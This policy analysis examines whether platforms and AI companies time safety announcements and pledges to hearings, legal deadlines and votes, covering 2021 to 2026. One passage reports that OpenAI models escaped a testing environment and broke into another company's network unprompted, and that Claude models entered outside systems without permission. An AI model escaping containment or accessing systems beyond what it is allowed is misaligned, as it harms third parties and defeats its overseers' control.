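Suppose a post appeared on a Tuesday in a quarter with thirteen Tuesdays, four of them inside two-day windows. The post had a 31% chance of landing in a window by luck, almost three times the 11% in the simple calculation. The test makes this adjustment for every post. If 1,500 of the 10,000 random calendars give a count at least as high as the real one, the probability of getting such a count by chance is 15%.

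CoinCalc's built-in options do not do this. One scatters events uniformly over the whole period, ignoring weekdays and recesses. Another preserves the typical gaps between events but not the days on which they fall. Someone studying pledges would have to write the restricted version themselves, though it takes only a few lines of code.

### Scandals and verdicts

Even a permutation test cannot separate the effect of a hearing from the effect of whatever caused it. Kern (2021), in *YouTube, TikTok and Snap to tell senators today*, notes that the October 2021 hearing took place one day after 17 news outlets published dozens of articles based on leaked Facebook documents. A safety announcement that week would have been close to both events. The articles alone would have given a company enough reason to make one, and the leak had already drawn Congress's attention.

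Court cases create the same difficulty. Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA* shows senators in 2026 using jury verdicts against social media companies to argue for the bill. Broadband Breakfast describes another hearing with technology executives as taking place amid trials, proposed laws and growing pressure from advocates. A company that announced new protections in the same month as a hearing might have been concerned about an upcoming trial instead. The announcement could also have prompted the committee to schedule the hearing.

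One partial solution is to list major scandals and verdicts, using criteria as strict as those for the list of hearings, and to look separately at hearings that had no such event in the preceding weeks. If announcements also cluster around these hearings, the hearings are a more likely cause. This comparison leaves few cases, as does the one with scandals that led to no hearing, and people will disagree about which scandals were major.

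### Why some announcement is always close to a hearing

Platforms announce policy changes often. Decode Democracy, a campaign run by the nonprofit MapLight, counted at least 321 changes by nine social media platforms between August 1, 2019, and January 22, 2021 (*All Change, No Fix*, 2021). Facebook made 110 of them, Twitter 65 and Google 51. That is about four changes a week across the nine platforms, and about one every five days at Facebook.

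If the changes had been spread at random over the period, any seven-day window would have had a 98% chance of containing at least one change by one of the nine platforms, and a 76% chance of containing one by Facebook. A two-day window would have had a 70% chance of containing a change by any of the nine. The real figures are probably somewhat lower, because the changes came in bursts with quieter weeks between them. Still, it would not be unusual for at least one platform to have changed its policies in the week before a hearing.

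Siegmund and colleagues distinguish two rates. One is the share of hearings with an announcement nearby, which rises toward 100% as a company makes more announcements. The other is the share of announcements with a hearing nearby, which stays near the base rate however often the company makes them, provided that it ignores the hearings. Accusations about timing usually rely on the share of hearings, but only the share of announcements is informative for a company that makes announcements as often as Facebook.

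Decode Democracy's figures are only a rough guide for the test. They come from press releases and news reports, and they include notable cases of enforcement as well as new rules. The period they cover included a pandemic and a presidential election, and 123 of the changes, more than a third, concerned elections and other civic matters, while 53 concerned public health. A change that affected all of one company's platforms counts once, but several changes in one post can count separately. For child safety, Steve Wood, a former deputy head of the British regulator ICO, has produced a count of platform changes that is a closer match.

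Decode Democracy concludes that platforms "invariably" react to crises and public pressure. Its timeline shows bursts of changes around the pandemic, the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and the election. But a company could not have written rules about COVID-19 before the disease existed, and an election is a natural time to revise election rules. Delays that cannot be explained this way are stronger evidence. For example, Facebook had no policy against vaccine disinformation until December 3, 2020, less than two weeks before the first COVID-19 vaccinations, although the anti-vaccine movement was decades old.

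The period also contains a misleading overlap. On October 28, 2020, six days before the election, the chief executives of Facebook, Google and Twitter testified to a Senate committee about their legal protection from lawsuits over users' posts. The day before the vote, Twitter clarified how it would treat premature claims of victory, according to Decode Democracy. That was within a week of the hearing, but the election explains the date far better than the hearing does.

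### Evidence of motive

A company whose announcements really do cluster around hearings may want to weaken a bill, or it may want to benefit from the extra press coverage of child safety in those weeks. Both motives produce the same pattern of dates, so researchers cannot distinguish them with statistics, but they sometimes can with evidence from inside the company.

Lawsuits have produced some evidence of companies' motives. TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers in March 2023, the month its chief executive testified to a House committee. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* describes a complaint by the state of Kentucky that quotes internal documents about the feature. According to the complaint, TikTok measured the feature's success partly by "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and not by whether teenagers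 spent less time on the app. In an experiment, average use fell from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. TikTok said the complaint took misleading quotes and outdated documents out of context. If the complaint is accurate, the documents are good evidence that TikTok wanted favorable coverage, but they do not show that it chose March because of the hearing.

Documents about a company's general attitude are less useful. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes an internal document on how Meta responds to regulation, which jurors saw at the states' trial against the company in August 2026: "Sometimes we comply in the most minimal or literal way possible." Instagram's director of product design said he did not remember whether he had written it. The passage concerns compliance with existing laws, not pledges meant to prevent new ones. A former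 data scientist, George Volichenko, testified that he was told Instagram's well-being team existed mainly to protect the company in lawsuits. If so, the team's features may have been a response to litigation more than to Congress.

A feature announced before it is ready suggests the company was in a hurry. On May 1, 2018, about three weeks after testifying to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg announced Clear History, a tool to let Facebook users delete browsing data the company had collected about them. He compared it to clearing cookies in a web browser, according to Fortune (2018). BuzzFeed News' *Mark Zuckerberg Promised A Clear History Tool Almost A Year Ago* later reported that the tool was "barely an idea" when he proposed announcing it at Facebook's annual developers' conference. Planning for the conference starts at least six months ahead, and organizers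 had to fit the tool into his speech. Nine months after the announcement, it was still unavailable. Facebook said it was taking longer than expected to get the tool working properly, and denied that it used privacy promises as a distraction.

The unfinished product and the late change to the speech are much better evidence of a reaction to pressure than the date, which was set by a conference planned long before. They do not show whether Zuckerberg was more worried about Congress, the press or his users, all of whom were angry at the time. A test with seven-day windows before hearings would have missed Clear History because it was announced after the testimony.

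A moved launch date can tie an announcement more closely to a particular event. The 2021 emails about Adam Mosseri's testimony are an example, though they concerned a reorganization of Meta's researchers rather than a safety feature. For a safety feature, the useful records would be the engineers' estimate of when it would be ready, the launch date on the company's internal calendar, and any message explaining a change. If the company moved the launch earlier the day after a committee announced a hearing, and someone gave the hearing as the reason, there would be little need for a statistical test.

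## Platform announcements before hearings and before laws take effect

Most accusations that a platform timed a child-safety announcement to events in Congress concern a few well-known cases, nearly all at Meta. The table shows the time between each announcement and the hearing or vote that critics had in mind. Instagram's "PG-13" settings, which limit teenagers to posts roughly suitable for a film with that rating, did not come shortly before any such event, so the table pairs them with an earlier hearing at which two former Meta researchers testified.

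| Announcement | Date | Event in Congress | Gap | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram pauses Instagram Kids, a planned app for children under 13 | September 27, 2021 | Senate hearing with Facebook's head of safety, September 30 | 3 days before | It wanted time to consult parents, experts and policymakers |
| Instagram launches Take a Break reminders | December 7, 2021 | Senate hearing with Adam Mosseri, December 8 | 1 day before | The reminders help teenagers manage their time |
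| TikTok sets a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18 | March 1, 2023 | House hearing with its chief executive, March 23 | 22 days before | It chose the limit after consulting researchers |
| Meta hides posts about self-harm and eating disorders from teenagers | January 9, 2024 | Senate hearing with Mark Zuckerberg, January 31 | 22 days before | Not a response to any particular event |
| Meta limits who can send teenagers direct messages | January 25, 2024 | The same hearing | 6 days before | Not a response to any particular event |
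| Instagram launches Teen Accounts | September 17, 2024 | House committee vote on KOSA, September 18 | 1 day before | Legal and regulatory pressure was not the cause |
| Instagram introduces "PG-13" settings | October 14, 2025 | Senate hearing with former Meta researchers, September 9 | 35 days after | Parents already know the film rating |

Four of the seven announcements came within the seven days ending with the event, although the one about message limits was barely inside that period. This is not evidence of clustering, because the table leaves out the companies' other announcements.

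The two announcements that came 22 days ahead are harder to classify. In both cases the committee had already published the hearing date, so the company knew it was coming. But TikTok also had a more urgent problem than child safety, because on the day it announced the limit, another House committee approved a bill that would let the president ban the app over its Chinese ownership.

Meta announced its PG-13 settings five weeks after the September hearing described in Bloomberg Government's *Meta 'Consistently' Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025), and one day after California's governor signed several bills on children's online safety. Meta could no longer have stopped those bills, but it might still have wanted to influence others.

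### What critics and companies said

Not every critic attributed the timing to Congress. When Instagram paused work on its app for children, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal said it should abandon the project. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, later attributed the pause to an outcry from parents and watchdog groups. That outcry had begun months before the hearing, and in May 2021 more than 40 attorneys general had asked Facebook to drop the plan. The hearing may have determined which week the company paused the project, but the company had other reasons to pause it.

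In January 2024, 9to5Mac's *Social media CEOs testifying to congress on teen safety* said the timing of Meta's new measures likely "wasn't coincidental". It also quotes Josh Golin, head of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, who blamed years of inaction and embarrassing lawsuits as well as the hearing. In 2025, Golin said announcements like the one about the PG-13 settings were meant to forestall legislation and reassure parents.

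Some critics also questioned whether the measures were new. The Tech Oversight Project called Meta's announcement of January 9 nearly identical to one from 2019. It seems to have meant a February 2019 change, listed in Mootz and Blocker's *UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment*, in which Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm and stopped showing milder ones in search and recommendations. The two announcements overlap, but "nearly identical" is an exaggeration, because the 2024 measure would also keep such posts out of teenagers' feeds, even when an account they followed had shared them (Ortutay, 2024).

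Meta's denial that it was responding to a particular event is hard to check, partly because Meta could have decided to build a feature for other reasons and still have timed the announcement to the event. Sanli (2024), in *Instagram and Facebook continue to tighten teen settings*, reported the message limits on January 25. Zuckerberg's written testimony to senators six days later, which Meta published in *Our Work to Help Provide Young People with Safe, Positive Experiences*, listed the limits among Meta's protections as steps it had "recently announced".

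In the same testimony, Zuckerberg supported a law that would require app stores to get parents' approval before teenagers under 16 download an app. Apple and Google would have to do most of that work. His support for the law is clearer evidence of what Meta wanted from Congress than the date of any announcement. However, he did not argue that the message limits made other legislation unnecessary.

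Some of the protections had not reached all teenagers by the hearing. Meta said on January 9, in *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps* (2024), that it was starting to introduce the content restrictions and would finish "in the coming months". Companies often introduce features gradually for technical reasons, but Meta could describe the restrictions to senators before all teenagers had them.

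### What court documents add

Court documents have so far shown more about why Meta delayed protections than about why it announced them on particular days. In February 2026, senators wrote to Zuckerberg about private accounts for teenagers and asked which teams or people had delayed the feature despite an internal recommendation (Senator Britt's office, 2026).

Testimony at the states' trial that August also concerned delay. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reported that former Meta data scientist George Volichenko said company leaders did not approve making Quiet Mode, which silences late-night notifications, the default for younger teenagers. He said that turning on such features by default would have noticeably reduced how much people used the app.

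Instagram made Take a Break a default in late 2024, almost three years after launching it. A lawyer for Colorado pointed out that the change came after the states sued Meta in 2023 (Michigan Public, 2026). Mosseri denied that Instagram had stalled and said most teenagers had not wanted the feature, according to The Jerusalem Post. If the lawsuit did prompt the change, Meta still took about a year to make it and released it a day before a committee vote.

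The hearing can explain even less about the original launch in December 2021. The day before he testified, Mosseri published a blog post that cited results from early tests, so Instagram must have already built the reminders. The hearing could have affected when Instagram released them and which results the company published. The post reported that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on, but not how few had set them.

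None of the trial documents that journalists have described show that Meta chose a safety feature's launch date because of a hearing. More might have come out if the trial had continued. It was expected to last until late September, but on August 26 Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

### Critics choose dates too

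Companies' critics also make announcements just before hearings. On October 3, 2021, two days before she testified to the Senate, Frances Haugen revealed on television that she had leaked Facebook's documents. The Tech Oversight Project responded to Meta's January 9, 2024 announcement the same day and called for the passage of KOSA. Common Sense Media also responded that day with its *Statement on Meta's New Content Policies for Kids and Teens* (2024), in which its founder said the announcement proved parents were right to be concerned.

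Damaging documents can also come out near a hearing by coincidence. Thirteen days before Zuckerberg's testimony, Fortune (2024) reported on newly public internal documents from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta and mentioned the coming hearing. The state's attorney general may have welcomed the timing, but the court's schedule could explain it equally well.

Advocacy groups exist to influence lawmakers, so few people would object if their press releases clustered around hearings. But their activity makes it harder to tell why a company announces a protection in the week of a hearing. The company may be responding to these critics, who are themselves preparing for the hearing.

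### The British children's code

Companies know legal deadlines long in advance. Britain's Children's code, officially the Age Appropriate Design Code, took effect in September 2020, but companies had 12 months to comply. It applies to services that children under 18 are likely to use, and requires high-privacy defaults unless there is a compelling reason for an exception.

*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) gives the fullest public count of changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap made before and after that deadline and that were meant to improve children's privacy or safety. Steve Wood searched the companies' websites and press coverage, and recorded the date and type of each change and whether the company mentioned a law. If one post announced several changes, he counted each separately. He found 128 changes between 2017 and early 2024, of which Meta made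 61, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11.

| Year | All changes | Changes to defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | 0 |
| 2018 | 7 | 0 |
| 2019 | 12 | 8 |
| 2020 | 10 | 4 |
| 2021 | 42 | 25 |
| 2022 | 16 | 9 |
| 2023 | 30 | 12 |
| 2024 (first months) | 8 | 5 |

The companies announced four times as many changes in 2021 as in 2020, and six times as many changes to defaults. Wood concludes that the code was probably the main cause. He also connects the increase in 2023 to the EU's Digital Services Act, which bans platforms from showing children ads based on profiling, and to Britain's Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed that year.

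The companies rarely cited a law as their reason. Wood found only five references to legislation, four to the Digital Services Act and one to an EU directive on audiovisual media. None mentioned the Children's code, although he credits it with the largest increase. He suggests that companies avoid praising new laws because this could encourage legislators to pass more. That is plausible, but without such a mention, the case for the code's influence has to rest on the timing and content of the changes.

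The count also leaves out changes that companies never made public, and Wood's team heard about some of these, including major ones. Wood wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed and why. Eight replied, and none provided a detailed breakdown by law. He had also been a deputy commissioner at the regulator that wrote the code, and the research center that published his report receives funding from the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for rules of this kind. However, he lists every change with a link to the announcement, so readers can check his work.

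### How many changes came just before the deadline

One of Wood's claims is wrong, at least on its most natural reading. In a passage about the 25 default changes of 2021, he writes that 21 "of the changes" came in summer or early autumn, around the deadline. His list gives only years, but many of its links also appear in Mootz and Blocker's list, which gives months. Seven of the 25 changes come from one TikTok post published in January 2021, one from an Instagram post in March, and two from the Instagram post published the day before Mosseri testified in December. That leaves at most 15 that could date from summer or early autumn.

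Wood may have meant 21 of all 42 changes that year. About 20 of those 42 link to posts from July to September, so this reading fits his list much better. In both cases the share is well above the quarter expected from an even spread over the year, but 15 out of 25 is a weaker pattern than 21 out of 25.

The 15 default changes also come from only about seven posts, so the cluster is smaller than it looks.

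The dates and contents of those posts are stronger evidence than their number. Instagram announced private accounts for younger teenagers on July 27, 2021, 37 days before the grace period ended on September 2. Google and YouTube followed on August 10 and TikTok on August 12, three weeks before the deadline. Congress had little scheduled in August, and *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing Haugen's documents only in September, so neither a hearing nor the leak explains these dates well.

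The measures also resembled the code's requirements. Google kept location history off for everyone under 18, YouTube turned off autoplay and made uploads private by default, and Instagram made new accounts private for users under 16, or under 18 in certain countries. A company has little reason to vary a safety feature's age limit by country unless the law or a regulator's expectations vary too.

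TikTok's January changes are more ambiguous. The company made accounts private by default for users aged 13 to 15 and restricted downloads of their videos, in line with the code. It may have been complying early, since the grace period had already begun, but the timing is weak evidence of that because the deadline was still almost eight months away.

### A separate count of changes

Mootz and Blocker, who work at the research organization Children and Screens, counted 91 changes to YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Amazon's marketplace and Google Search between May 2018 and September 2023. Five researchers searched company announcements, and the results were then checked for consistency. Like Wood, they generally counted each change in a post separately. Wood checked his list against theirs and added a few changes he had missed, so the two counts are not independent.

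The researchers' total of 91 changes cannot show that the code caused them, because they counted only changes that brought a platform closer to compliance. Their summary describes all 91 as "catalyzed by the Code", but they later acknowledge not having established direct causation. At least five of the changes date from 2018, before the regulator published a draft of the code. One of these let people report spam, phishing and malware in Google's search results, which has little to do with children.

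Mootz and Blocker list nine changes in age-appropriate design in the first half of 2021, then ten in July and August alone. Their category for safety and well-being, which includes a lot of ordinary content moderation, has no such peak. Four of its 14 changes that year came between July and September, about as many as an even spread would produce. The code's September deadline would explain why age-specific changes increased just beforehand while other safety changes did not.

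This contrast is much weaker when posts are counted instead of changes. The ten changes in July and August came from four posts, and the nine earlier ones came from three. Four posts in two months is still a higher rate than three in six months, but one fewer post in August would have made a noticeable difference. How closely the features matched the code's requirements is therefore better evidence of whether companies acted because of it than either total.

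### From defaults to user tools

5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026) summarizes Wood's second report, which found 108 changes between 2024 and 2026 across 70 platforms, including social media, games and AI chatbots. Only five platforms responded to requests for information, and several large ones said they lacked the resources. The total is not comparable with the earlier report's, because that report followed only four companies, for about seven years.

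Both reports cover Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat, which makes these companies' types of change easier to compare. Defaults made up about half of their changes in the first period. In the second, their largest category was user tools such as parental controls, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). On the other platforms, defaults remained the most common type, particularly age checks.

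This shift does not necessarily mean the large platforms became less protective. A company can make teenagers' accounts private by default only once, and afterward that protection no longer appears as a new change. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, raises this possibility but notes that tools are easier to announce and harder to verify. 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* blames weak enforcement and argues that companies left their riskiest and most profitable default practices alone. Both explanations could be right if companies had already changed the defaults that cost them least.

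The shift suggests that a new law does not always produce new defaults. The children's codes under the Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025, in the middle of the second period, and the largest companies still introduced more tools than defaults. But laws had some effect. Wood found that 46 of the 70 platforms checked or estimated users' ages in some way, and Posos Devrani notes that many of them cited the Online Safety Act as the reason. Companies in the earlier period almost never gave a law as their reason.

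### How a hearing differs from a deadline

Meta's January 2024 message limits show how hard it can be to tell whether a company is responding to a hearing or preparing for a law. Wood treats the limits as part of a wave of changes that followed the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act, while critics connected them to the Senate hearing. Six of the eight changes Wood lists for 2024 link to the two posts Meta published in January before Zuckerberg testified.

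The hearing explains the date better than the Online Safety Act does, because the hearing was six days away. The Act had passed three months earlier, and its children's codes would not take effect for another 18 months. The Act could still have influenced the feature, since it requires platforms to assess the risk of strangers contacting children. New Mexico's lawsuit, which accused Meta in December 2023 of exposing children to sexual solicitation, could also have influenced it.

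A company preparing for a hearing benefits from announcing even an incomplete feature, because executives can describe it to senators. A company facing a legal deadline needs the feature to work by then but doesn't have to tell anyone. The unannounced changes that Wood heard about may have been efforts to comply with a law, but they would have been useless for impressing a committee. Lists of public announcements therefore probably understate how much companies do because of laws relative to hearings.

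How closely a protection matches the law is a better guide to which kind of event prompted it than whether it is a default or a user tool. Take a Break was a tool, but the same December 2021 post also announced that people could no longer tag teenagers who did not follow them. The January 2024 message limits and Teen Accounts were defaults too, and both came just before events in Congress. TikTok's August 2021 post, shortly before the British deadline, combined defaults with prompts that asked teenagers to choose a setting.

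A law also makes it harder for a company to withdraw a safety measure. Instagram would have risked action by the British regulator if it had made teenagers' accounts in Britain public by default again, but no federal law stopped it from doing so in the United States. Meta, Google, TikTok, Snap and Amazon were willing to offer American teenagers many of the protections in the British children's code. But all five belonged to NetChoice, the trade group that sued to block California's version of the code, which would have required them to keep those protections in place. NetChoice won an injunction in September 2023.

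## AI company pledges around summits, White House events and votes

Platforms usually choose when to announce child-safety features, but AI companies have more often made pledges on dates set by a government. The table lists ten well-known cases since 2023, each with a hearing, vote or other official step that took place around the same time.

| Date | Pledge | Nearby event | Gap | Who set the date |
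|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | Seven companies accept the White House commitments | Senate hearing with Anthropic's chief executive, July 25 | 4 days before | White House |
| September 12, 2023 | Eight more companies accept them | Senate hearing with Microsoft and Nvidia, September 12 | Same day | White House |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies sign at the Seoul summit | EU governments' final approval of the AI Act, May 21 | Same day | Summit hosts |
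| August 29, 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to federal testing | Final votes on California's SB 1047, August 28 and 29 | Same day as the last vote | Companies and a federal institute |
| September 16, 2025 | OpenAI announces age prediction for ChatGPT | Senate hearing on chatbots and children, September 16 | Same day | OpenAI |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI promises to end open-ended chats for minors | Introduction of a Senate bill on AI companions, October 28 | 1 day after | Character.AI |
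| February 2026 | AI companies accept commitments at the New Delhi summit | The summit itself | None | Indian government |
| June 2, 2026 | An executive order invites companies to submit models for review | Commerce Department order to Anthropic, June 12 | 10 days before | President Trump |
| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Request to pass Senator Warner's AI safety bill, September 29 | Same day | White House |
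| December 3, 2026 | The same six companies accept deadlines | Congressional elections, November 3 | 30 days after | White House task force and companies |

Companies chose only two of these dates on their own, both in autumn 2025. The pledges listed here are the ones people remember, so the short gaps are no better evidence of clustering than those in the platform table.

The summits provide the least evidence about whether companies time their pledges to legislation. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments in Seoul on the day EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI. But the European Parliament had approved the act two months earlier, and the commitments could hardly have stopped it. In New Delhi, companies promised to share anonymized data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Legislatures at the time were debating severe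 risks and the effects of AI on children, so these promises would have been a poor way to head off a bill.

### The White House and the Senate in 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made promises to the White House about testing, security and the labeling of AI content. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about how to regulate AI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed on September 12, the day the same subcommittee questioned executives from Nvidia and Microsoft. On September 13, Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held the first of several closed-door forums on AI.

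The September overlap may have been a matter of convenient scheduling for the White House, since Schumer's guests that week included the heads of Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, which had all just signed the pledge. Schumer said that everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI.

No major AI safety bill was near a floor vote in either month, and the senators who led the subcommittee had only published an outline of one. A company that wanted to discourage legislation would still have had reason to make a pledge that early, since pledges work best before a bill has momentum. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien left open whether the July commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

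The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and the White House said it would pursue both an executive order and legislation. The order came on October 30, 2023, and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. This fits the building-block reading. But Congress passed no comparable law, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

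Companies did choose the date of one announcement that summer. Ee and O'Brien note that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after the White House event. The launch also came the day after Amodei testified, and either event could have influenced its date.

### Federal testing and California's SB 1047

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models before and after release. The same day, California's legislature gave final approval to SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue them over severe harm. The Assembly had passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate then accepted the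 Assembly's changes.

The legislative session ended on August 31, and disputed bills often get their final votes in the last days of a session. About four weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company was working on an agreement with the institute, so the final votes did not start the negotiations. They might have affected when the parties announced the result.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Anthropic, which had won amendments, told Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, so it seems unlikely that Anthropic signed in order to stop the bill.

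Influencing the bill's fate is a more plausible motive for OpenAI. When the institute announced the agreements, Altman wrote that it was important for this kind of testing to happen at the national level, which was also his company's argument against the bill. The legislature had all but decided by then, so only Newsom was left to persuade. He vetoed the bill a month later. His veto message mentioned the institute's work on national security risks, but his main objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. The agreements may have made the veto a little easier to defend, but there is no sign that they caused it.

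### Chatbots and teenagers in autumn 2025

OpenAI and Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, chose the dates of their own pledges. On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A week later, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month. On September 11, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions.

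On September 16, hours before Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages. People who seemed to be under 18 would get a more restricted ChatGPT. The lawsuit and the FTC's questions explain why the company was working on such protections, but not why it announced this one that day. It had no product to launch, since it did not begin introducing age prediction until January 2026. Like Facebook's early announcement of Clear History, this suggests a reaction to pressure, most likely from the hearing, though only internal records could confirm that.

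OpenAI released the parental controls on September 29, 2025, the same day Newsom signed the law that now requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. That law concerns catastrophic risks, not parental controls, and OpenAI had already promised to release the controls by about then. Anyone comparing announcement dates with every AI law would still count this as a match.

Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. The announcement came the day after Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify ages. The company is unlikely to have planned the change overnight, but it may have known the bill was coming, since Hawley had chaired the September hearing. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. It also faced lawsuits from several families,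 the first filed a year earlier.

Character.AI gave up much of what the bill's central provision would have taken away, rather than picking out only the cheaper provisions. The lawsuits are therefore a more convincing explanation than an attempt to forestall the bill, because they could cost the company money whether or not Congress acted. Minors made up less than 10% of its users, according to its chief executive, so the concession was also smaller than it sounds.

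### Voluntary review and an order that was not voluntary

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to let the government assess their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated the order as a sharp change for an administration that had favored leaving the industry alone. It gave officials no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). A company makes a pledge when it agrees to take part, but the order itself is not one.

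Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an export-control authority it seldom invokes to direct Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down worldwide within hours. The department fully lifted the restrictions on June 30. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. Five Democratic senators described these events in a letter published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

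In the summer of 2026, the most immediate regulatory threat to an AI company came from the executive branch. The Commerce Department had taken a company's best models off the market in an afternoon, while Congress would have needed months to pass a law. A company might reasonably join a voluntary review to make another such order less likely. That response to government pressure would have little to do with the legislative calendar.

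Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also reviewed a draft of the review framework and submitted edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). On August 3 the administration said it had finished the framework on schedule, but did not release the text. On August 4 it met with AI companies, and the five senators published their letter, arguing that a proper review process needed a statute.

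Two months later, the framework was still secret (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Outsiders could not compare the promised review with any bill, so they could not judge whether the companies had accepted something demanding or removed whatever they disliked.

### The weeks before the accord

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so. Anthropic then reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own.

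By mid-September both the industry and Congress were under pressure. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on September 15, reported that technology executives wanted rules but the president and Congress were in no hurry to write them. Some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

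Republicans also faced local opposition to data centers, which *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes as a political problem for the party before the November 3 elections. The White House event took place five weeks before the vote.

### What the six companies signed

On September 29, Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House and later published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI in general. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign, though Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch.

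The text, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", takes up about a page. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and paraphrases most of it. Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking or otherwise entering systems in unintended ways.
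2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord includes no penalty and set no deadlines when it was signed. It does not require companies to publish the audits or give the government access to a model. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

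The accord also does not rule out a law. In it, the companies accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and they promise to carry them out whether or not a law requires it. The quoted wording would make it harder for a company to use the accord as an argument against all legislation, but it refers only to "these steps", so it offers no support for a law that goes further.

Signatories and officials disagreed about how much the accord settled. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A text that both men could support was unlikely to be strict, and six companies with different views on safety will tend to agree only on what the most reluctant of them can accept.

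### Senator Warner's bill

Earlier that day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill that did not yet have a number. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it by objecting. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives the bill's main provisions, which differ sharply from the accord's.

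| | Warner's bill | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | The companies, at regular meetings |
| Government access to new models | At least 45 days before release | None |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security | To the company's own board committee |
| Outside scrutiny | The AI Safety Board | An auditor that the company hires |
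| Legal force | Enforceable standards | None |

The accord most closely matches the bill's requirement that developers have safety plans. It omits the parts that would reduce companies' control, which are early government access, reports to the government and standards written by someone else. Companies trying to forestall the bill would produce this pattern. Some companies might already have been giving the government early access under the June order, but they could decline that review, which lasted at most 30 days.

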